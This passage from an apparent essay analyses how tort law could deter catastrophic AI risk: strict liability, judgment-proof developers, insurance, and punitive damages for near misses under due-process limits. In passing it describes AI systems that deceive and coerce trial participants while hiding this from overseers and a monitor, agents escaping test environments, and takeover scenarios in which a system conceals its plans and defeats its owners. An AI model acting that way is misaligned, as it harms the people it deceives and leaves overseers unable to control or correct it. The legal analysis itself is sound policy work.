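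Porcaro admits that his case "isn't a slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally applied this doctrine to injuries and property damage rather than data theft or financial loss. The third Restatement's rule, reprinted in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, likewise covers only physical harm. The Hugging Face incident is also weak evidence that the risk remains when everyone is careful, because better monitoring might have caught the agents in time. A court might therefore conclude that negligence law was adequate. A federal appeals court reasoned this way in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), when it refused to hold a chemical company strictly liable for a leak from a railway tank car. Careful handling could have prevented the leak, and the court saw no reason to think negligence liability would fail to encourage such care.

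The doctrine fits misuse badly because the third Restatement considers the danger that remains when everyone takes reasonable care. A terrorist who uses a model to build a weapon is not taking reasonable care, so a court may not count the danger he adds. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to impose this kind of strict liability on people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. According to a comment in the Restatement, the danger of guns comes from their improper use, not their sale. Existing law therefore fits a developer whose own agent escapes during a test better than one whose customer commits a crime.

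A legislature could remove these obstacles. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm they cause.

### Whether AI is too common

Under the third Restatement, an activity in common usage cannot be abnormally dangerous, however much harm it does. Driving is common because many people do it, but according to Shavell, an activity that only one company carries out can also count as common if it is pervasive in the community, as a gas company's pipelines are. Courts have sometimes classed operating a dam, transporting hazardous substances and displaying fireworks as common.

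This is a problem for Weil because, although few firms can train a frontier model, a single developer whose model runs on millions of phones resembles the gas company. He can answer that the relevant activity is training the model, which most people never do. That answer works best before the model is released. Ramakrishnan expects it to weaken as more developers, including foreign ones, become able to build models with dangerous capabilities.

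Shavell would abolish the requirement that an activity be uncommon for strict liability to apply. Suppose one person in a town does something so dangerous to the neighbours that strict liability is justified. If many others start doing the same thing, each is as dangerous as the first and the town suffers more accidents in total, yet the requirement now exempts all of them from strict liability. Shavell found no other country with such a requirement, and concludes that the advisers who drafted the 1938 Restatement invented it.

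The common-use objection is a weak policy argument against strict liability for catastrophic risk, because a model that could help cause a pandemic doesn't become safer when ten companies offer one like it. Under current law, though, the objection is a serious obstacle for claimants, whether the harm is ordinary or catastrophic.

Courts might avoid the problem by applying strict liability only to dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, which remain rare even if chatbots are common. Ramakrishnan replies that the boundaries would be hard to draw. If the ability to attack a power grid is abnormally dangerous, a court would still have to decide whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code is too, and then the ability to find them in simple code. He thinks judges could draw these lines only by weighing risks against benefits, as they already do in negligence cases.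 Basing the rule on the size of the harm, as the model bill does, avoids classifying capabilities but concentrates liability on the losses that a developer is least able to pay for.

### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, while they receive only part of the benefit they create. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. A rule covering all misuse would make the developer pay for the theft, even though the same lessons help many honest students.

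The accident model can include these benefits. Let *R* be what the firm would earn from a release after paying for precautions, *H* the expected harm that remains, and *B* the benefit to other people that the firm cannot charge for. Society gains from the release if

*R + B > H*

A strictly liable firm releases the model only if *R > H*, because it ignores *B*. A firm that has met the negligence standard releases it whenever *R > 0*, because it ignores both *B* and *H*. In the example, *R* is $25 million and *H* is $40 million. If *B* is $30 million, the release would gain society $15 million, but strict liability prevents it. If *B* is $10 million, the release would lose society $5 million, but negligence allows it. Neither rule is right for every release, but when *B* is at least as large as *H*, negligence allows only releases that benefit society.

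Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and subsidize developers for the benefits they don't capture. With a $30 million subsidy, the strictly liable firm in the example would gain $15 million by releasing the model, the same amount society gains. Weil adds that uncaptured benefits justify sparing developers from liability only if liability would reduce those benefits by more than it reduces the risks. If a developer can make its model much safer without making it much less useful, liability will mostly lead it to do so.

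Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could calculate the right subsidy for a technology with so many uses. He also argues that a general subsidy would not fix how models behave. Suppose a developer must pay whenever someone uses its model's answers about safe doses of a common medicine to harm himself. The developer will train the model to refuse such questions too often, however large the subsidy, because refusing reduces the damages it owes. Only a subsidy tied to useful answers to such questions would change this.

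This objection is strong for everyday uses of AI. Most people who ask about medication doses have good reasons, and the developer earns almost nothing from any single answer. The objection is weaker for some catastrophic risks. A model can give good medical advice without being able to design a new pathogen, so a rule limited to pathogen design would threaten few ordinary benefits. Hacking is different because defenders need the same skills as attackers. Ramakrishnan suggests that publishing the weights of a model that can hack might help defenders more than criminals. If so, strict liability for the crimes could leave everyone less secure.

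Strict liability could also encourage developers to publish model weights, which is the riskier form of release. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, its logs can help victims prove that an attacker used the model. If the developer publishes the weights, victims may never learn that the attacker used it. Publishing can therefore reduce the developer's expected damages under both strict liability and negligence. But Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence, publishing the weights without a good reason also makes the developer more likely to lose in court, whereas nothing offsets the incentive to publish under strict liability. This objection applies fully to catastrophic misuse, because an attacker planning mass harm would have good reason to prefer a model that nobody can monitor.

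### Paying twice for insurance

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could harm the people it is meant to protect. He criticizes strict enterprise liability, under which companies that distribute AI commercially would pay for the injuries it causes, with liability insurance covering the claims. Many victims already have health insurance or other policies that cover many of the same losses, so the public would pay for overlapping coverage through both its own premiums and higher prices. Geistfeld accepts that strict liability may reduce risk when fault is hard to prove. Even then, people are worse off if they value the added safety less than the added cost of insurance.

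Strict liability might have to prevent many injuries to justify its added cost. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI systems cause $100 million of injuries a year, victims' own insurance already covers them, and claimants can prove negligence for only a tenth of that amount. Suppose also that delivering each dollar of damages costs another dollar, in line with the estimates Shavell reports for the liability system. Under negligence, the injuries and the cost of delivering damages total $110 million. Under strict liability, they would total $200 million if it prevented no injuries. To break even, strict liability would have to prevent 45% of the injuries, which would reduce the injuries and the delivery costs to $55 million each.

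Real figures could be far more favourable to strict liability. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect insurers to meet the demand for AI coverage, as they have for earlier kinds of liability. Their prediction that companies will be able to buy insurance doesn't answer Geistfeld's point that the public may pay for the same protection twice.

His objection is strongest for frequent, moderate injuries to a product's own customers, who have insurance and pay the higher prices. It is much weaker for a catastrophe, because many victims would never have bought the product and their own insurers might fail too. The duplication is also limited to what a developer and its insurers can pay, while the harm that extra care might prevent can be many times larger.

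In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026), Geistfeld separately criticizes strict products liability for malfunctions. Developers tend to give safety measures absolute goals, such as filtering out harmful content. Even a good filter therefore counts as malfunctioning whenever it lets something harmful through, because it has failed to do what its designers intended. He calls the resulting liability a "perfection tax" on safety measures. A developer might avoid the tax by leaving the filter out, if it would then owe nothing. Under the broader rule that Weil proposes, it would owe damages with or without a filter, so installing one would still save it money.

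The liability rule can differ between AI systems. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) would use negligence, products liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the application and the type of harm. A legislature taking this approach could leave a chatbot's mistaken medical advice to negligence law and impose strict liability when a developer's own agent escapes and damages other people's property. It would still have to decide how to treat a model that gives ordinary advice to millions of people and could also help one of them build a weapon.

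## Harm larger than the developer can pay

Strict liability makes a developer liable for all the harm it causes, but no court can take more than the developer has. Lawyers call an injurer judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it might owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyses how this limit changes behaviour. Someone with $30,000 will treat the risk of a $100,000 liability exactly like the risk of a $30,000 one, because he loses everything either way. Shavell also imagines an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, only because it can never lose more than its $100 million.

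### A developer with $5 billion

Suppose the developer in the running example is strictly liable but has only $5 billion. It expects to pay 1% of that, or $50 million, without the safeguard and 0.4%, or $20 million, with it. The safeguard therefore saves the developer $30 million but costs $50 million, so the developer does not buy it, even though it would spare other people $60 million of expected harm. The developer would need about $8.3 billion for the safeguard to be worth buying.

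Limited assets can also lead a firm to release a model it would otherwise abandon. In the earlier example, the release that would earn $75 million before safety spending did more expected harm than good, so a strictly liable firm that could pay in full would have abandoned it. A firm with only $5 billion expects to make $5 million by releasing the model with the safeguard and $25 million by releasing it without. It therefore releases the model without the safeguard, and society loses $25 million on average.

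Shavell found that the problem is smaller under negligence, where a firm that can pay more than half of the harm still gains by buying the safeguard. A firm with $6 billion would therefore take more care under negligence than under strict liability. This is a reason to prefer negligence for developers of moderate wealth, if courts can identify the missing safeguard and victims can prove that it would have helped.

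The prospect of bankruptcy also has one small effect that encourages spending on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes the economist Randolph Beard's point that some of the money a firm facing bankruptcy spends on safety would otherwise have gone to the victims. This makes care cheaper for the firm, but the discount shrinks as accidents become rarer. In the example, it is worth 0.4% of $50 million, or $200,000, which is far too little to change the firm's decision.

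### Why the gap grows with the harm

Let *A* be the firm's assets and *h* the harm, with *A* smaller than *h*. A safeguard that lowers the risk from *p₀* to *p₁* is worth *(p₀ − p₁)h* to society but only *(p₀ − p₁)A* to the firm. A larger harm therefore raises the safeguard's value to society but not to the firm. The table shows this for the same safeguard and the firm with $5 billion in assets.

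| Harm if the disaster happens | Safeguard's value to society | Safeguard's value to the firm | Share of the harm the firm could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $30 million | $30 million | 100% |
| $10 billion | $60 million | $30 million | 50% |
| $100 billion | $600 million | $30 million | 5% |
| $1 trillion | $6 billion | $30 million | 0.5% |
| $16 trillion | $96 billion | $30 million | 0.03% |

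The firm has some reason to make a disaster less likely, but no reason to make one smaller unless it could survive the smaller loss. It gains nothing from containment that would reduce a $1 trillion disaster to a $10 billion one, because it goes bankrupt in both cases.

A negligence rule also fails to deter once the possible harm is large enough. If that harm is $1 trillion, a court might reasonably expect the developer to spend $1 billion on the safeguard. The developer would rather be negligent, because its expected bill is still only $50 million.

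### How company law sets the ceiling

A company's shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. If damages exceed what the company can pay, a bankruptcy court divides its property among its creditors. Secured lenders, to whom the company has pledged particular property such as a data centre, collect from that property first. Accident victims usually share what is left with suppliers and other unsecured creditors.

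A company can deliberately limit how much victims could collect from it. In *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, Che and Spier model an entrepreneur who takes on secured debt to keep assets out of the reach of future accident victims. For a given amount of borrowing, secured debt gives the entrepreneur a stronger incentive to take care than junior debt or outside shareholders would, but the entrepreneur borrows too much. In the model, paying victims before secured lenders stops the excessive borrowing but also weakens the incentive to take care.

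Courts sometimes make a parent company or other shareholder pay for a subsidiary's wrongs. Shavell thinks this can reduce risk if the parent has assets at stake and can control what the subsidiary does. This could matter for an AI lab inside a very large company, but an independent lab has no rich parent that a court could make pay.

### What a court could collect

An AI company's market value is the price investors put on its future profits, which a court can't collect in cash. In March 2025 investors valued Elon Musk's company xAI at $80 billion. Trout estimates that the 200,000 chips in its main supercomputer were worth roughly $4 billion, and xAI may have been renting them. Much of the rest of an AI company's value lies in its algorithms, brand and staff. Creditors would struggle to sell the algorithms and brand, and the staff can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce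 non-compete agreements.

Trout asked in 2025 which developers could survive a sudden bill of $20 billion. He found it extremely unlikely that the bill would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions, but plausible that it would bankrupt most of the smaller developers. OpenAI was harder to judge. Investors had just valued it at $300 billion, but by one report it had lost $5 billion in 2024. It probably didn't have $20 billion in cash. It might have raised the money from investors, or they might have rushed to sell their shares.

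Anthropic was in a similar position. Its revenue was running at about $2 billion a year and investors valued it at about $60 billion, but it was not yet profitable. Trout thought it might be able to pay and survive by raising more money, if the disaster did not scare investors away. Both companies' revenues were growing very fast, so these 2025 figures may understate what they could pay now.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, says liability can deter a company only up to its liquidation value, which is what its property would sell for if it closed. This limit seems too low for a company that could keep operating, because it can sell new shares to pay damages, or a bankruptcy court can give the victims shares in the reorganised business. PG&E, a California utility, paid wildfire victims partly in its own shares when it left bankruptcy in 2020. The owners can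 therefore lose everything the business would still be worth after the disaster. For an AI company, that might be much less than its value the day before, because customers could leave and governments could forbid it to run its models.

On these figures, the first ceiling is probably hundreds of billions of dollars for the technology giants. For an independent developer, it could be anywhere from a few billion to hundreds of billions, depending on whether investors would still believe in the company after the disaster.

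### Three sizes of unpayable harm

The smallest harms that a developer cannot pay for exceed its own assets but not what insurers could cover. Trout puts the practical limit of commercial insurance for one company at about $20 billion, so the $10 billion disaster is in this range for the firm with $5 billion. The firm will not choose to buy full cover, because half of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on strangers. A legislature could require it to buy insurance or to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that both rules may shut out firms that ought to operate. A $10 billion asset requirement would exclude the developer even after it bought the safeguard, although the remaining $40 million of expected harm is less than 1% of its assets.

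The damage from a larger disaster could exceed what insurers and governments can pay. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that an AI system might help someone release a worse virus. American property and casualty insurers together hold a surplus of about $1.1 trillion to cover every kind of claim, according to Trout. A government can raise more, but $16 trillion is over twice what the US federal government spends in a year. Paying for the damage with public money also doesn't deter developers unless the government charges them for the risk beforehand.

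Pooling developers' assets would increase the amount available to pay for harm. So would catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes so that investors cover losses too large for insurers. Neither could cover a loss of $16 trillion. For losses beyond the pool's limit, the law has to influence the developer's behavior before the disaster, through safety rules or damages for smaller accidents.

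In the worst case, nobody is left to sue or no court is left to hear the claim, so even a developer with unlimited money would expect to pay nothing. Insurance and pooled funds can't help directly, because they also pay out after the event.

| Remedy | More than the developer has | More than insurers and governments can pay | Nobody left to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | Only up to the policy limit | No |
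| Sharing the loss across the industry or the state | Yes | Only up to the limit of the fund | No |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Yes | If a near miss comes first | If a near miss comes first |
| Safety regulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means only that the remedy can apply to harm of that size. A regulator may still write bad rules, and an insurer may charge the wrong premium.

Insurance might reduce the worst risks indirectly. Weil argues that the precautions that prevent insurable losses, such as protecting model weights from theft and containing models during tests, would largely prevent catastrophes too. Trout makes a similar argument. This reasoning is convincing for an agent that escapes through a badly secured test environment, since the same weakness could let out a more dangerous agent later. It is less convincing for a danger that isn't preceded by smaller accidents.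 A company could have very few minor accidents and still train a model that causes no trouble until it can do enormous damage.

### "They would die too"

Bankruptcy limits how much developers can lose in a lawsuit, but a model that killed everyone would also kill them and their families. They therefore already have a reason to be careful that does not depend on courts.

The developer's employees would bear only a tiny share of the loss, however. Suppose a release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction, and each person alive would want $10,000 to accept that chance of dying. For 8 billion people, the cost is $80 trillion. If the developer has 10,000 employees, their share is $100 million, or one part in 800,000. Adding five relatives for each employee raises it to $600 million, or about one part in 130,000. If the release would earn the employees $1 billion between them, they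 would still gain more than the cost of the risk to themselves and their relatives. The $80 trillion also leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

Fear of death deters people much more when they believe the risk is high. Few employees would accept a one-in-three chance of dying for any salary. Many people would accept a smaller risk, as soldiers and mountaineers do, but even a risk of that size is an enormous danger when everyone else shares it. Managers may also underestimate the risk, and Trout expects overconfidence to be common among the founders of young AI companies. A manager who thinks a competitor will soon release an equally dangerous model may see little extra danger to himself in releasing his own first.

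Some managers also care about other people and would give up a great deal to avoid a small chance of killing them. That is a good reason to hope for careful managers, but they would be acting on more than their own share of the loss. The reply also fails for catastrophes short of extinction. If a virus killed a million people, the damages would be more than any company could pay, and most of the developer's staff would probably survive.

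### When a large firm has enough to lose

Trout came to doubt, to his surprise, that limited assets are the main problem. He suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. The simple model counts only what a company owns today and ignores the future profits it would lose in bankruptcy. He thinks other pressures matter at least as much, including the race for market share and competitors' ability to benefit from safety research they did not fund.

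He chose $20 billion because insurers could cover roughly that much, but a catastrophe can cause far more harm than that. So although his finding shows that insurance would add little to what the richest developers already have at stake, they may still have too little at stake.

Suppose a developer's owners would lose $300 billion if it went bankrupt, and a disaster would do $1 trillion of harm. If the developer is strictly liable, it would pay up to $1.8 billion (0.6% of $300 billion) for a safeguard that lowers the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.4%. Society would want it to pay up to $6 billion (0.6% of $1 trillion). The developer would therefore buy such a safeguard for $50 million but refuse one that costs $3 billion.

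Large assets are therefore enough to make a developer take the precautions that matter when those precautions cost little compared with what its owners could lose. Better monitoring and a longer round of tests probably qualify. Postponing a major release for six months may not, especially if competitors would take the customers in the meantime. The developer counts those lost customers as a cost of waiting, although for society much of that business has only moved to another company. The firm would refuse worthwhile precautions against a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 if they cost between $1.8 billion and $96 billion.

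### *Overcoming Judgment-Proofness*

In February 2026 the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) published Weil's research article on this problem, *Overcoming Judgment-Proofness*. Trout, who cited the article before publication, reports that it treats judgment-proofness as the main distortion in the industry and bases its policy recommendations on that view. He says Weil would prefer insurance that pays only after a developer has exhausted its own assets.

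Where coverage starts matters because insurance can make a firm careless. If a policy covers the whole $10 billion and the insurer can't tell whether the developer has installed the safeguard, the premium is the same either way, so installing it saves the developer nothing. If the policy covers only the second $5 billion, the developer still risks its own $5 billion, and the safeguard still saves it $30 million. If the insurer can also check for the safeguard, it will charge $30 million less for the policy. The total saving is $60 million, equal to the harm prevented, so the developer buys the safeguard.

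The arrangement works only for losses the insurer can pay. Weil accepts in his July 2026 essay that insurers are judgment-proof too. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a $1 trillion disaster has no reason to include in its premium the part of the loss it could never pay. He proposes that developers share liability for larger losses, with public backstops above what private insurers can bear. For losses that nobody could pay, he wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, while the developer still has the money.

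## Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's plan for losses that nobody could pay builds on an older rule about wrongdoers who often escape liability. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping. That is the reasoning behind doubling the damages when half of injurers escape. More generally, when the harm is *h* and the injurer pays with probability *q*, the right total is

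*h / q*

Compensation makes up *h* of this, and punitive damages make up the rest.

No multiplier works for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue, because *q* is then zero. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes charging the developer earlier, when a smaller harm shows that the developer ran the risk. The developer would compensate the people it hurt and also pay the expected cost of the catastrophe that didn't happen.

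Weil imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and the AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive an equal share of that, $20 million, in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. On this view, the deployer was lucky, because a system with larger ambitions might have hidden its misalignment until it could do far more damage.

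The economist Robin Hanson had already suggested something similar. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that its owners lose control. Hanson, in *Foom Liability*, worries less than many people about this scenario, and wanted a policy that would cost little if the danger turned out to be small. He proposed strict liability with damages of

*D = (M + H) × Fᵏ*

*H* is the victims' harm, and policymakers choose the values of *M* and *F*. The exponent *k* is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The signs include intentional deception, self-improvement and the theft of other people's property. If *M* is $10 million, *F* is 2 and *H* is $20 million, an accident with five warning signs costs the developer $960 million, and a sixth sign doubles that amount.

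Weil told AXRP that Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil finds the formula arbitrary because it weighs every sign equally and several signs are matters of degree. He would rather have the jury estimate the expected harm directly.

### Weil's formula

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, sets one claimant's punitive damages at

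*S = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ)*

Suppose a release carries a 1-in-12,500 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $80 million, which no court could collect. The release also has a 10% chance of causing a near miss that does $20 million of harm to one company.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Uninsurable harm to be expected from the developer's conduct | $80 million |
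| *Cₚ* | This claimant's compensatory damages | $20 million |
| *Cₜ* | All the compensable harm to be expected from the same conduct | 10% of $20 million = $2 million |
| *Eₚ* | How far precautions against this claimant's injury also reduce the uninsurable risk | 1 |
| *Eₐ* | The average of that figure over all compensable harms | 1 |

The award is 80 × 20 / 2, or $800 million. The near miss has a 10% chance of happening, so the developer expects to pay $80 million in punitive damages, which equals the uninsurable loss it imposes on others.

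The result depends heavily on how a court reads *Cₜ*. Weil defines it as expected harm, but then suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done, since the developer will presumably withdraw the system after its first failure. On that reading, *Cₜ* is $20 million and the award is only $80 million, so the developer expects to pay $8 million, a tenth of what it should. The drug trial example has the same problem, because a total award of $2 billion makes the deployer bear the whole risk only if the near miss was certain to happen. The formula does what Weil wants only if *Cₜ* is the harm that someone could have expected before the release.

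The last fraction compares elasticities. If halving the claimant's expected injury would also halve the uninsurable risk, *Eₚ* is 1. If it would reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, *Eₚ* is 0.2. Suppose the release could cause two kinds of near miss, each with a 10% chance of doing $20 million of harm. In one, an agent escapes from its test environment, and *Eₚ* is 1. In the other, a chatbot gives bad financial advice, and *Eₚ* is 0.2. *Cₜ* is now $4 million and *Eₐ* is 0.6, so the punitive award is about $667 million for the escape and $133 million for the bad advice. The developer still expects to pay $80 million in punitive damages overall, but preventing the escape saves it five times as much in punitive damages as preventing the bad advice.

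The company in the single near-miss example would collect $820 million for a $20 million loss. *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2003) discusses such windfalls as a consequence of existing theories of punitive damages. Hanson later added that part of the money should go to "a much more diffuse recipient" than the victims. Several states already take a share of punitive awards, and the developer's incentive is the same whoever receives the money.

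### Fewer warnings, same danger

Suppose the developer finds a fix that halves the chance of the near miss but leaves the catastrophe as likely as before. If the award stays at $800 million, the developer's expected punitive damages fall from $80 million to $40 million. The fix also prevents $1 million of expected harm, so the developer would pay up to $41 million for something worth only $1 million to society.

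Weil's formula corrects for this because halving the chance of a near miss also halves *Cₜ*, which doubles the award to $1.6 billion and keeps the expected payment at $80 million. But the court must know that the chance was 5% and not 10%, which nobody can tell from one accident. As the chance falls further, the award also soon exceeds what the developer can pay. If the developer has $5 billion and reduces the chance to 1%, the award is $8 billion, but the developer can pay at most $5 billion, so its expected payment falls to $50 million. At a 0.1% chance, it falls to $5 million.

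In comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that liability could push developers to eliminate warnings without much reducing the risk of catastrophe, so he says the formula should put heavy weight on elasticity. The weight helps when there are several kinds of near miss, as with the escape and the bad advice, but when there is only one kind, *Eₚ* equals *Eₐ* and the weight cancels out.

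In the same comments he describes a stricter rule that allows punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large one. Under that rule, a developer gains much less from a useless fix. But if the best way to prevent the near miss does nothing to prevent the catastrophe, the court awards no punitive damages and the developer pays nothing for the $80 million of risk. Trout (2024) warns in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that harms correlated with uninsurable risks might be hard to find.

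A developer could also hide a near miss after it happens. Hugging Face did not know whose model had broken into its systems until OpenAI contacted it. If that message could have cost OpenAI hundreds of millions of dollars, its lawyers might have advised against sending it. Polinsky and Shavell's remedy for concealment is a larger multiplier, but a larger award also gives developers more to gain from concealment. A legislature that adopted Weil's proposal would probably need to require developers to report such incidents, with a separate penalty for failing to report or lower damages for those that do.

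Private settlements raise a similar problem. A victim who has lost $20 million and doesn't realise how dangerous the system was may accept $30 million and sign a confidentiality agreement.

### How many near misses come first

The award needed for each near miss is the harm from a catastrophe divided by the number of near misses expected per catastrophe. In the running example, the near miss is 1,250 times as likely as the $1 trillion disaster, so the award is $800 million. Weil notes that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten, he doubts that punitive damages would make developers take the most extreme risks seriously.

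| Size of the catastrophe | Award if there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe | Award if there are 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| $16 trillion (the estimated US cost of COVID-19) | $16 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| $80 quadrillion (8 billion deaths at $10 million each) | $80 trillion | $8 quadrillion |

On these figures the proposal could work for a $1 trillion disaster and perhaps for a pandemic, but hardly for extinction. In one of Weil's examples, a system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, which at $10 million per life is an expected loss of $80 billion, even ignoring future generations. A developer certain to have a near miss would owe $80 billion, and one with a 10% chance of a near miss would owe $800 billion if it happened. Few companies could pay $80 billion, and none could pay $800 billion. Insurance may not add much to what they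 could pay, because some states, including California and New York, don't let insurers cover a policyholder's punitive damages.

In the scenario Hanson considers, an AI system can take over only if it improves rapidly, changes its values, hides its plans and defeats its owners' attempts to stop it. Because all of this must happen, he argues, failed attempts should be much more common than successful ones. Weil likewise expects failed takeovers, such as a system that scams people to build up resources before someone shuts it down. He also points out that developers only have to expect a near miss for the threat of punitive damages to influence them. If the threat works perfectly, they prevent the near misses and courts never award punitive damages.

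This makes it plausible that near misses outnumber catastrophes, but gives little indication of whether there are ten or a thousand for each one. The ratio may also fall as models improve, because a more capable system is better at hiding its plans and less likely to fail at an early stage. Weil concedes that liability doesn't work well if developers can be confident that near misses are unlikely, and says that governments might then need to approve AI systems before release. He sees no strong reason to think developers can be that confident.

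### Due process

The US Constitution forbids states to take property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court reads this as a limit on punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Court threw out a $2 million punitive award to a man who had lost $4,000 because his new car had been repainted before he bought it. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual or potential harm to the claimant, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct.

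The Court went further in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). An insurance company refused to settle claims against a driver, then left him facing a judgment far above his policy limit. A Utah court awarded him and his wife $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court found the punitive award excessive and wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation will satisfy due process. When the compensation is substantial, the limit may be as low as one to one.

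An $800 million award is 40 times the compensation in the running example, and the drug trial award is 200 times. If a court cut the $800 million to nine times the compensation, the award would be $180 million and the developer would expect to pay $18 million, less than a quarter of the risk it created. If the court allowed only a one-to-one ratio, the developer would expect to pay $2 million. In general, a nine-to-one limit lets Weil's proposal work fully only if expected uninsurable harm is at most nine times expected compensable harm. Weil believes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate, so the limit would reduce awards in the cases he cares about.

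The *State Farm* ruling also weighs against Weil's reasoning. The Utah court had defended the award partly with a multiplier argument, citing testimony that the insurer's secretive conduct would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. The Supreme Court answered that this had little to do with the couple's harm, and that courts may not use punitive damages to decide "other parties' hypothetical claims". Weil's formula charges the developer for possible harm to billions of people who are not in court and have not been hurt. The Court left room for higher ratios when an injury is hard to detect or an especially bad act causes only a small economic loss, but neither exception clearly covers a $20 million accident.

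His best precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). An oil company had tried to cheat its business partners out of royalties with a worthless deed. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, a ratio of 526 to one. Three justices reasoned that the scheme could have cost the partners millions if it had succeeded. They quoted a West Virginia court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could still make him pay thousands of dollars, because he might easily have killed someone.

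A near miss involving AI looks much like that shot. However, the oil company had acted deliberately, and the Court has since narrowed what counts as potential harm. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and it explained that potential harm means harm to the plaintiff. That rule reduces Weil's award to almost nothing, because a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of about $10 for any one plaintiff if a life is valued at $10 million.

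Weil hopes that legislation would help. The due process limit is partly meant to give defendants fair notice of how severely a state may punish them, and a statute that set out the formula would give AI companies that notice. But the Court also objects to large awards as arbitrary and out of proportion to the harm, and notice wouldn't resolve that objection. A legislature might have more success with a civil penalty, paid to the state, for companies that create uninsurable risk. Courts would review such a penalty under different rules, including the ban on excessive fines.

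In *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, Calandrillo (2012) calls the Court's ratio arbitrary and argues that it ignores the economics of deterrence. Three justices dissented in *State Farm*, two of them because they thought the Constitution doesn't limit the size of punitive awards. A future Court could rule differently, but a developer deciding on a release today could reasonably assume a single-digit limit.

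### Malice or recklessness

State law also requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and a strictly liable developer may not even have been careless. Weil would drop this requirement because, whenever part of the harm is uninsurable, compensation alone gives developers, whatever their state of mind, too little reason to take care.

Polinsky and Shavell argued in 1998 that the law's emphasis on reprehensible conduct fits badly with deterrence, but Weil admits that judges did not follow them. Many people think punitive damages exist to express society's disapproval, so a company that did nothing wrong shouldn't have to pay them. A court can apply strict liability to AI without affecting other industries, but *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes that judges cannot drop the malice requirement only for AI, so carmakers and hospitals would face the new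 rule too. Weil puts more hope in legislatures, which could limit the rule to AI.

Some claimants might be able to prove recklessness under current law. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A claimant's lawyer would cite it as evidence that they knew of the danger. But a developer who knows a technology is dangerous isn't reckless if they take every precaution they can find, and Weil most wants punitive damages to apply to careful developers whose systems are still dangerous.

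He still supports the idea. Harvard Law School's notice for his February 2026 talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, lists punitive damages alongside strict liability and compulsory insurance that grows with a model's capabilities.

### Can a jury put a number on it?

Weil suggests estimating *N* with tests of the model. For each way a system might cause a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that it is capable of doing so and the chance that it would, if capable. If they put the first at 2% and the second at 0.4%, multiplying them gives the 1-in-12,500 chance in the running example, and an expected loss of $80 million for a $1 trillion disaster. Adding up the scenarios evaluators can think of gives a lower bound for *N*, because there may be others.

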